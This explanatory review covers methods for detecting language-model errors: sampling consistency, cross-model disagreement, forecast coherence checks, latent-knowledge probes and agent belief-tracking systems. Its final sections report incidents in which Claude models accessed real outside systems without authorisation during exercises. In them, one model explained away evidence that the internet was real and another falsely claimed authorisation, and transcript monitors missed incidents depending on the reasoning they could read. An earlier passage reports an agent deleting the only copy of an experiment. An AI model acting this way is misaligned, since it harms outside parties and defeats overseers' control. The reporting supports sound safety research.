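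Grouping can also cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and 1998 in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need an extra step, because two good biographies of the same person may cover different facts. The researchers split each biography into single claims, generated questions for each claim to answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

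### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help with errors a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are. For each question, they compared the model's top-choice answer with 15 randomly sampled answers. They defined a self-consistent error as a wrong top-choice answer with the same meaning as all 15 samples.

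They then tested several detectors on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a set of science questions called SciQ:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
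| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.46 follows almost entirely from the definition of self-consistent errors. Their entropy is near zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors can look slightly safer than correct answers. The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative because they don't compare samples.

Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between repeated samples became much rarer as model size increased. The number of self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

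### Tests on newer models

More recent models also repeat their mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, in 77% of cases at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

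Ding also ran a smaller test of three Claude models from Anthropic, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus was the most consistent of the three, but it got about two fewer questions right than Sonnet. The test had too few questions to show which model is better, and some of the official answers may be wrong. But a 36% error rate is far too high to accept an answer just because the samples agree.

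Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the model chose answers partly by their letter. Shuffling the options between samples would expose some of this false agreement.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects wrong answers by turning reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, which use the same network in both modes. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

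Reasoning also prevented many errors. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user would see fewer wrong answers, but repeated sampling would be less likely to expose the remaining ones.

Taking more samples doesn't help much. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of choosing a particular wrong option each time. With 31 samples, that option wins a majority about 99% of the time. The vote looks more decisive, but it only measures the model's preference more precisely. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that such fixed preferences could account for nearly all the agreement on wrong answers in five open models, including versions of Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They could account for less of it in GPT-4.1, especially on mathematics problems, although the researchers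 collected the GPT-4.1 data differently. Agreement still gave some information about whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

A more consistent model can also be more prone to error. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians confirmed. This held after accounting for the models' benchmark scores.

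### Asking a second model

A second model can catch some repeated errors because it may not share them. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

They used this to improve the classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A second model processes the first model's answer, another classifier reads the second model's activity, and the final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Of the four second models tested, a larger one from a different family helped most, though even models with 3 billion parameters helped a little. Both classifiers had to learn from answers already marked right or wrong, so the method doesn't rely on coherence alone.

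The 9.6% figure may make models seem more independent than they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

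The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose one model is consistently wrong on 100 questions, and a second is wrong on 16 of them. If they make the same error on 60% of those 16, they share 9.6 errors out of 100. The second model is useful mostly because it gets the other 84 right. When both models are wrong, comparing their answers is much less likely to reveal the error.

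Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare models without any marked answers. Their score is

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between this model's answers and the other models' answers

Suppose a model always gives the same answer, and that answer has a similarity of only 0.2 to the other models' answers. The model's own answers have a similarity of 1 with one another, so repeated sampling gives an uncertainty of 0, while the comparison between models gives 0.8.

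In the main tests, the researchers took two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one, which kept the total at ten. They also tested two larger models on short factual questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works best when a question has one correct answer. It works poorly for summaries, because two good summaries of an article can differ a lot.

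Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models often make the same mistakes. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 71%. Unrelated errors would have matched about 38% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which model that was.

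### Betting against a forecaster

Asking related questions can expose contradictions that repeating the same question does not. Suppose a model gives a 0.60 probability that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate conversation, a 0.55 probability that it won't. Even if the model gives the same two answers every time, they add up to 1.15 instead of 1.

If a model forecasts a 60% chance that a bill passes and a 55% chance that it doesn't, a bettor can profit without knowing anything about the bill. The bettor sells the model one ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the bill passes and another for $0.55 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.15 and pays out exactly $1, for a sure gain of $0.15. If the probabilities added up to less than one, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

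Checking a model's answers for contradictions is especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can check them against the outcome yet. However, the answers must all be based on the same information. An agent's beliefs should change as it acts and learns more, so a difference between its earlier and later answers is not necessarily a contradiction.

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, along with rephrased or related versions of them. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong. The forecasts about the bill would score 0.15.

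| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on every rule except the most complex one.

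The researchers then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the forecasts did not become more coherent in general. Violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%.

These models are now old, but greater ability doesn't necessarily eliminate contradictions. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. They rotated or mirrored positions without pawns, which shouldn't affect who is winning. In 0.6% of positions, this changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

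### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A bettor's gain per pair of tickets is a crude measure, because it treats a gap of 0.15 the same at every probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a market that starts at the model's forecasts and moves its prices as the bettor trades. Their arbitrage metric is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee in that market. For a probability p for an event and q for its negation, it is

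V = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is 0.023 for the bill, where p = 0.60 and q = 0.55. It is 0.099 for p = 0.99 and q = 0.16, which also add up to 1.15. The second contradiction is more serious because p implies a 1% chance that the event won't happen, while q implies a 16% chance. The researchers count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60.

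They applied ten logical rules to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. They compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if not. A positive correlation in this table means less consistent models were less accurate.

| Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
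|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded questions get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rules about conditional probabilities were the best guide, possibly because they are harder to satisfy without a good forecast. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the first rule in the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

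The comparison included few models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations are between models, so they could help someone choose a forecaster but don't show which of its forecasts are wrong. Potash's tests provide better evidence about single answers, because errors tended to be larger when the gap between the direct and calculated probabilities was wider.

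A fixed threshold would also produce too many alarms to be useful. On the prediction-market questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks. An operator could still look at the largest contradictions first.

### Does repairing the contradiction help?

The arbitrage calculation also produces a corrected pair of forecasts. In the bill example, the model's first answer gives a probability of 0.60, and its second implies 0.45. The corrected probability falls between them at 0.526, which leaves 0.474 for the negation.

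Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that automatically makes such corrections to GPT-4o mini's forecasts. The corrections made the forecasts more consistent on the rules they targeted, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

In the bill example, the correction uses only the model's two answers, so it can remove the disagreement but can't add information about the bill. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.9, the corrected 0.526 is coherent but far too low, and worse than the original 0.60. When two answers contradict each other by a large margin, looking for new evidence may therefore be more useful than correcting them arithmetically.

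Averaging a model's forecasts across rewordings of a question may not even make them fully consistent. Suppose three successive rewordings get forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Averaging each forecast with the next gives about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which still disagree. Repeating the process reduces such gaps but requires many more calls to the model.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

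A model's answers may not reflect all the information it contains. For example, it may repeat a common misconception because its training text did. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read beliefs from the network's internal activity rather than its answers. They had no list of correct answers to learn from, so they used the rule that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values.

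Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The network processes both, and a simple formula converts its activity for each into a probability that the statement is true. The method adjusts the formula to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

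Here p₁ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p₂ the probability for the "No" statement. The first term penalises pairs that don't add up to one. The second penalises indecision, since without it giving 0.5 to every statement would be a perfect solution.

| p₁ | p₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct answers. In one test, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, but the method's accuracy did not fall. This suggested that the method had found something closer to the model's beliefs than to its answers.

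However, any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the rule as well as truth does, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, suppose p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero whether or not the statements are true. As with false readings in a power grid, the check can't distinguish the right solution from others that satisfy the same equation.

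The proof shows that such solutions exist, not that the method would find them. To test whether it would, the researchers used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. In many runs, the method had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

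A more realistic version added a sentence in which a character called Alice gives an opinion, also chosen at random. The method then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Two standard ways of finding the strongest pattern in the data made the same mistake, and neither uses the negation rule. This suggests that the method's earlier success came largely from comparing the "Yes" and "No" statements, and much less from requiring their probabilities to be coherent.

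The network's activity still encoded whether each review was positive. When the researchers plotted that activity, the prompts split mainly by Alice's opinion, and each half split again, less clearly, by the review's sentiment. The negation rule did not favor the second split over the first.

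## What language-model agents believe about the state of their task

A language-model agent works through a task by issuing commands or calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A belief that was right at step 10 may be wrong by step 50, but the agent typically keeps a long transcript in which outdated facts, guesses and current facts all look alike.

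### Forty items in stock

Suppose an agent manages a shop's stock. Early in the transcript it counts 40 items of a product. Much later it logs a delivery of 20, and after that, 15 sales. The shop now has 45 items, but the agent plans its next order as though there were 60, because it added the delivery without subtracting the sales. To catch this in the transcript, a checker would have to find the 40, 20, 15 and 60, which may be pages apart, and work out that the count of 40 was correct only when it was made.

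If the agent keeps a record with a field for each quantity, one line of code can do the check:

opening stock + deliveries − sales = current stock

This is a conservation rule like the one for power flowing through a junction, and both can miss false beliefs that are consistent with each other. If the agent recorded the delivery from a supplier's email but the van never came, the numbers would still add up.

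| Situation | Stock in the record | Items on the shelf | Does the sum agree? | Does a shelf count agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 45 | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent forgot the sales | 60 | 45 | No | No |
| Delivery never arrived | 45 | 25 | Yes | No |

The missing delivery is a coherent error, so only a check against evidence, such as counting the stock on the shelf, can reveal it. Recording where each belief came from can still help, because an entry whose only source is an email is an obvious one to check by counting.

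### How PoS checks a record before accepting it

Most tasks don't reduce to a sum, so a checker also has to compare statements in ordinary language. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a system for this called Progression of States (PoS). Its record contains entities (such as a mug and a microwave), their states (such as "closed") and relations (such as the mug being on the counter). Each state and relation is stored with its source, a confidence level and any supporting evidence. The record also lists gaps, which are things the agent still has to find out or do.

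At each step, PoS does the following:

1. The agent chooses an action that addresses one of the gaps, and reads the result.
2. It drafts an updated record, which does not yet count as its belief state.
3. A component called the Belief Sentinel looks for conflicts within the draft, such as a microwave that is both open and closed. It also looks for conflicts between the draft and the evidence, such as a microwave recorded as open when the latest observation describes it as closed.
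4. The agent weighs the Sentinel's objections against the evidence, revises the draft and accepts it.

The Sentinel checks new and changed entries after every step and runs a broader audit every 8 or 32 steps, depending on the benchmark. Checking entries before accepting them matters because the agent uses the record to choose its next action. If the record lists the microwave as both open and closed, the agent can't tell whether it must open the door before putting the mug inside.

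The Sentinel runs on the same language model as the agent, so it probably shares the agent's misconceptions, much as a model can repeat the same wrong answer each time it is asked. It can still catch slips the agent makes while working on something else. The agent makes the final decision, however, and can reject a correct objection. For the stock example, a line of ordinary code would be more reliable and use less computation.

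### Coherent but stuck

An agent that keeps opening and closing the same microwave can have a perfectly accurate record and still never finish. PoS therefore also calculates a health score over the last eight steps:

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the fraction of gaps from the start of that period that are still open. S is the fraction of steps without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the record returns to an earlier state. PoS calculates P separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses whichever gives the lower score. A score of 0.25 or less triggers the alarm. If every gap is still open and two of the eight steps made progress, S is 0.75 and the score is 0.25, so the alarm sounds. If three steps had made progress and there was little repetition, the score would be 0.375 and the agent would continue.

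PoS then prompts the agent to stop a specific kind of behaviour. In one test, an agent investigating slow requests in an inventory service could not tell whether the service was waiting for a database or doing too much processing itself. It kept searching logs that could not settle the question. At step 22, PoS prompted it to stop repeating itself and find evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent found raised processor activity, and at step 27 it submitted the correct diagnosis. Luo and colleagues note that this evidence supported the diagnosis but did not rule out other explanations.

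### What happens without the validation

The researchers tested PoS on four benchmarks with three language models. These are the percentages of tasks completed or diagnosed correctly with Qwen3.7-Plus, the weakest of the three on most of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cases | Plain transcript | Best rival method | PoS | PoS without validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 134 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
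| LOCA-Bench (office and data work) | 525 | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| RCA-100 (causes of software failures) | 103 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| ClinDiag (medical diagnosis) | 604 | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 |

On ALFWorld, one model completed 20 fewer of the 134 tasks when validation was removed. The other two, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, each completed only three fewer, partly because they already completed at least 94% of the tasks. The effect was more consistent on LOCA-Bench, where removing validation lowered every model's score by 7 to 12 percentage points. That left PoS within about two points of the plain transcript or below it. On that benchmark, an explicit record seems to have helped little unless something checked it.

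In medical diagnosis, validation made a difference of less than one point for each of the three models. Luo and colleagues found that in many of the wrong diagnoses, the agent had received correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. In such cases, the record could be accurate and consistent even though the diagnosis was wrong.

These scores measure finished tasks, so they don't show how many of the Sentinel's objections were right. Part of the benefit may come from having a model look at every step twice, regardless of what it looks for. On RCA-100, PoS used about five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the plain transcript, and the Sentinel used 46% of them.

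### Recording how sure the agent is

If an agent records every claim as a fact, the record doesn't show whether the agent counted a delivery or read about it in an email. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) attaches one of seven labels to each claim: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. One model maintains the claims, and a second uses the goal, the claims and the latest observation to choose actions, without access to the full history.

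The researchers trained the two models together on a text adventure game. The first model earned rewards for updates that followed logically from the previous record and for claims that matched the true state of the game. The method therefore rewards coherence during training but does not flag incoherent beliefs during use. Another language model judged both criteria, so its mistakes could affect the training.

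Across three kinds of game, the system succeeded 72.8% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter base model and 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The same base models trained to choose actions directly reached 58.3% and 74.0%. The larger system's success fell to 65.3% when the researchers cut the seven labels to two, "confirmed" and "unknown", and to 45.3% when they replaced the labelled claims with a plain summary. Success was only 30.7% on ALFWorld, whose tasks differ more from the training game, compared with 27.9% for direct training.

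As the agent gathered evidence, the share of claims labeled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%, and the labels' Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28. Lower is better, so this was still worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. The poor result is partly due to the scoring method, which converts "unknown" to a probability of zero, so an agent that honestly labels a true claim "unknown" gets the worst possible score for it.

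### Keeping evidence after an undo

Agents that write software can often restore an earlier copy of their files after a failed repair, but they may also lose what they learned from the failure. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefWeaver, a system that keeps this evidence when the files are restored. It stores each possible explanation of the fault with the attempts and observations that bear on it. If one repair fails, the system can also lower the priority of related repairs it hasn't yet tried.

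Before the agent acts on an explanation, BeliefWeaver runs a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the environment. A language model then compares the result with what the explanation predicts and labels the explanation consistent, insufficient or contradicted. Only a consistent explanation can guide the next repair. Passing this check doesn't prove an explanation correct, because two explanations may predict the same result.

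On 113 tasks in a computer terminal, the average score rose from 48.6% for an ordinary agent to 53.7%. More than half of the gain came from saving good versions and undoing bad ones, which raised the score to 51.5% without any belief tracking. Adding only diagnostic tests to that setup lowered the score to 49.8%. Also adding the lasting record and the rule about consistent explanations raised it to 53.7%, but the researchers added those two together, so the separate contribution of each is unclear.

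The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to take over four of the recurring judgements, including the comparison of predictions with results. The score rose to 58.4%, and the cost of calls to the larger model fell by 54.8%. All these tests had an automatic scorer and a reliable way to undo changes, but an agent often can't undo an order it has placed or an email it has sent.

### Finding the first mistake in a run

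The systems described so far build a record while the agent works. Another approach is to search an ordinary transcript for the step where the agent went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one, judging each step only on what the agent could have known at the time.

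After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% their written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Steps were also wrong more often after a wrong step than after a correct one, at 40.4% versus 3.0% in software engineering and 58.1% versus 5.3% in computer use. About 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct, so checking only the last step would usually find nothing wrong.

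Feedback from the environment mattered more to agents' success than whether they noticed their own mistakes. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still completed 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but completed only 19% of the tasks, which the researchers attribute to poorer feedback.

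An agent can complete a task while holding a false belief. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as a success. The deletion was coherent with the agent's apparent belief that the files were disposable, and nothing in its later work contradicted that belief.

General-purpose language models are poor at finding the first mistake in a failed run. The best of six models identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Detecting whether a run had failed was easier. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures but, judging from its reported precision, also flagged about 55% of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures but flagged only about 17% of the correct runs.

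Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step. They scored it during training by multiplying the share of correct steps it recognised by the share of wrong steps it caught. A model that calls every step correct scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. Scout was better than the larger models at locating the first mistake.

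The researchers also used Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose instead, success was 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench. As a next step, the researchers propose the harder problem of catching mistakes during a run. The false-alarm rate would have to stay acceptable over dozens of steps, and an alarm would come too late if it followed an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

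### Models that explained away the real internet

A wrong belief can also come from the agent's instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

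Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was using the real internet. It wrote that a website's protection against automated visitors "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it considered that its plan would be wrong if the site were real, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When it found many real domain names, it took them as evidence of a very elaborate simulation.

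Anthropic later showed each result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

An internal research model investigated more carefully but still wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It had found that a security certificate matched the genuine one, but also that one reply had come back implausibly fast and a well-known public storage location was missing. It stopped much later, when it recognised the name of a real company. Separate copies of the model read 66% of its evidence as real, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed the part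 of the run where the model reached its wrong conclusion, it did so again 75% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but falsely believed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether the model had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted it, the model always answered that it had none. Checking whether the model recognised its target as real would have found no error in its beliefs.

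What a model writes may also differ from what guides its actions. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it said the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said that claim was too strong to base on the models' own statements. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text found hints of unspoken doubt in Mythos 5, but these tools can produce false details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

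### Could a belief check have raised an alarm?

An internal check would probably have missed the problem. "There is no internet access" conflicts with "this outside website responds", but adding "the website is simulated" removes the conflict. Mythos 5 repeatedly resolved conflicts this way, and its account of the situation stayed coherent. A checker that treated the instructions as fact would have found little to flag.

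If the agent recorded the premise as something the operator said, rather than something it had confirmed itself, it would at least leave room for doubt. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each result it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the results are independent, seven of them raise the probability that the internet is real from 1% to 56%. If the agent starts at 100%, no evidence can change its belief, because the probability that the internet is real starts at zero and updating only multiplies it.

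Real results would not be fully independent, since a designer who fakes one website well would probably fake others well too. So the probability should rise more slowly than in this example. Mythos 5's stated beliefs moved the other way. Anthropic paused the run at different points and asked about real-world effects. The share of answers that admitted such effects were possible peaked at about 88%, soon after the model had committed to its plan, then fell to about 15% within 200 actions and later to almost zero.

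The 79% figure suggests that a separate checker that saw the results without the agent's interpretation might have raised an alarm. But every result in that test came from the model's run on a misconfigured system, so the figure doesn't show how often the copies would mistake a good simulation for the real internet. If they often did, the checker would interrupt many legitimate exercises.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitor show that an agent's interpretation of its situation can greatly affect what gets flagged. The monitor is another Claude model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage or reckless behaviour. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, which led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor caught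 the incident only when it could read the agent's admission of harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases but would also produce more false alarms.

Even a correct alarm might not have changed what Mythos 5 did. In one replay, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, and the share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet always stopped the original plan, and in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out. Reminders about the limits of the task also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, but 40% when it came three turns earlier. An alarm that pauses the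 run is therefore safer than one that adds a warning to the transcript.

The operators could also have tested the premise without asking the model, because a connection to the outside world is visible in network traffic regardless of what the agent believes. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test or training run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.
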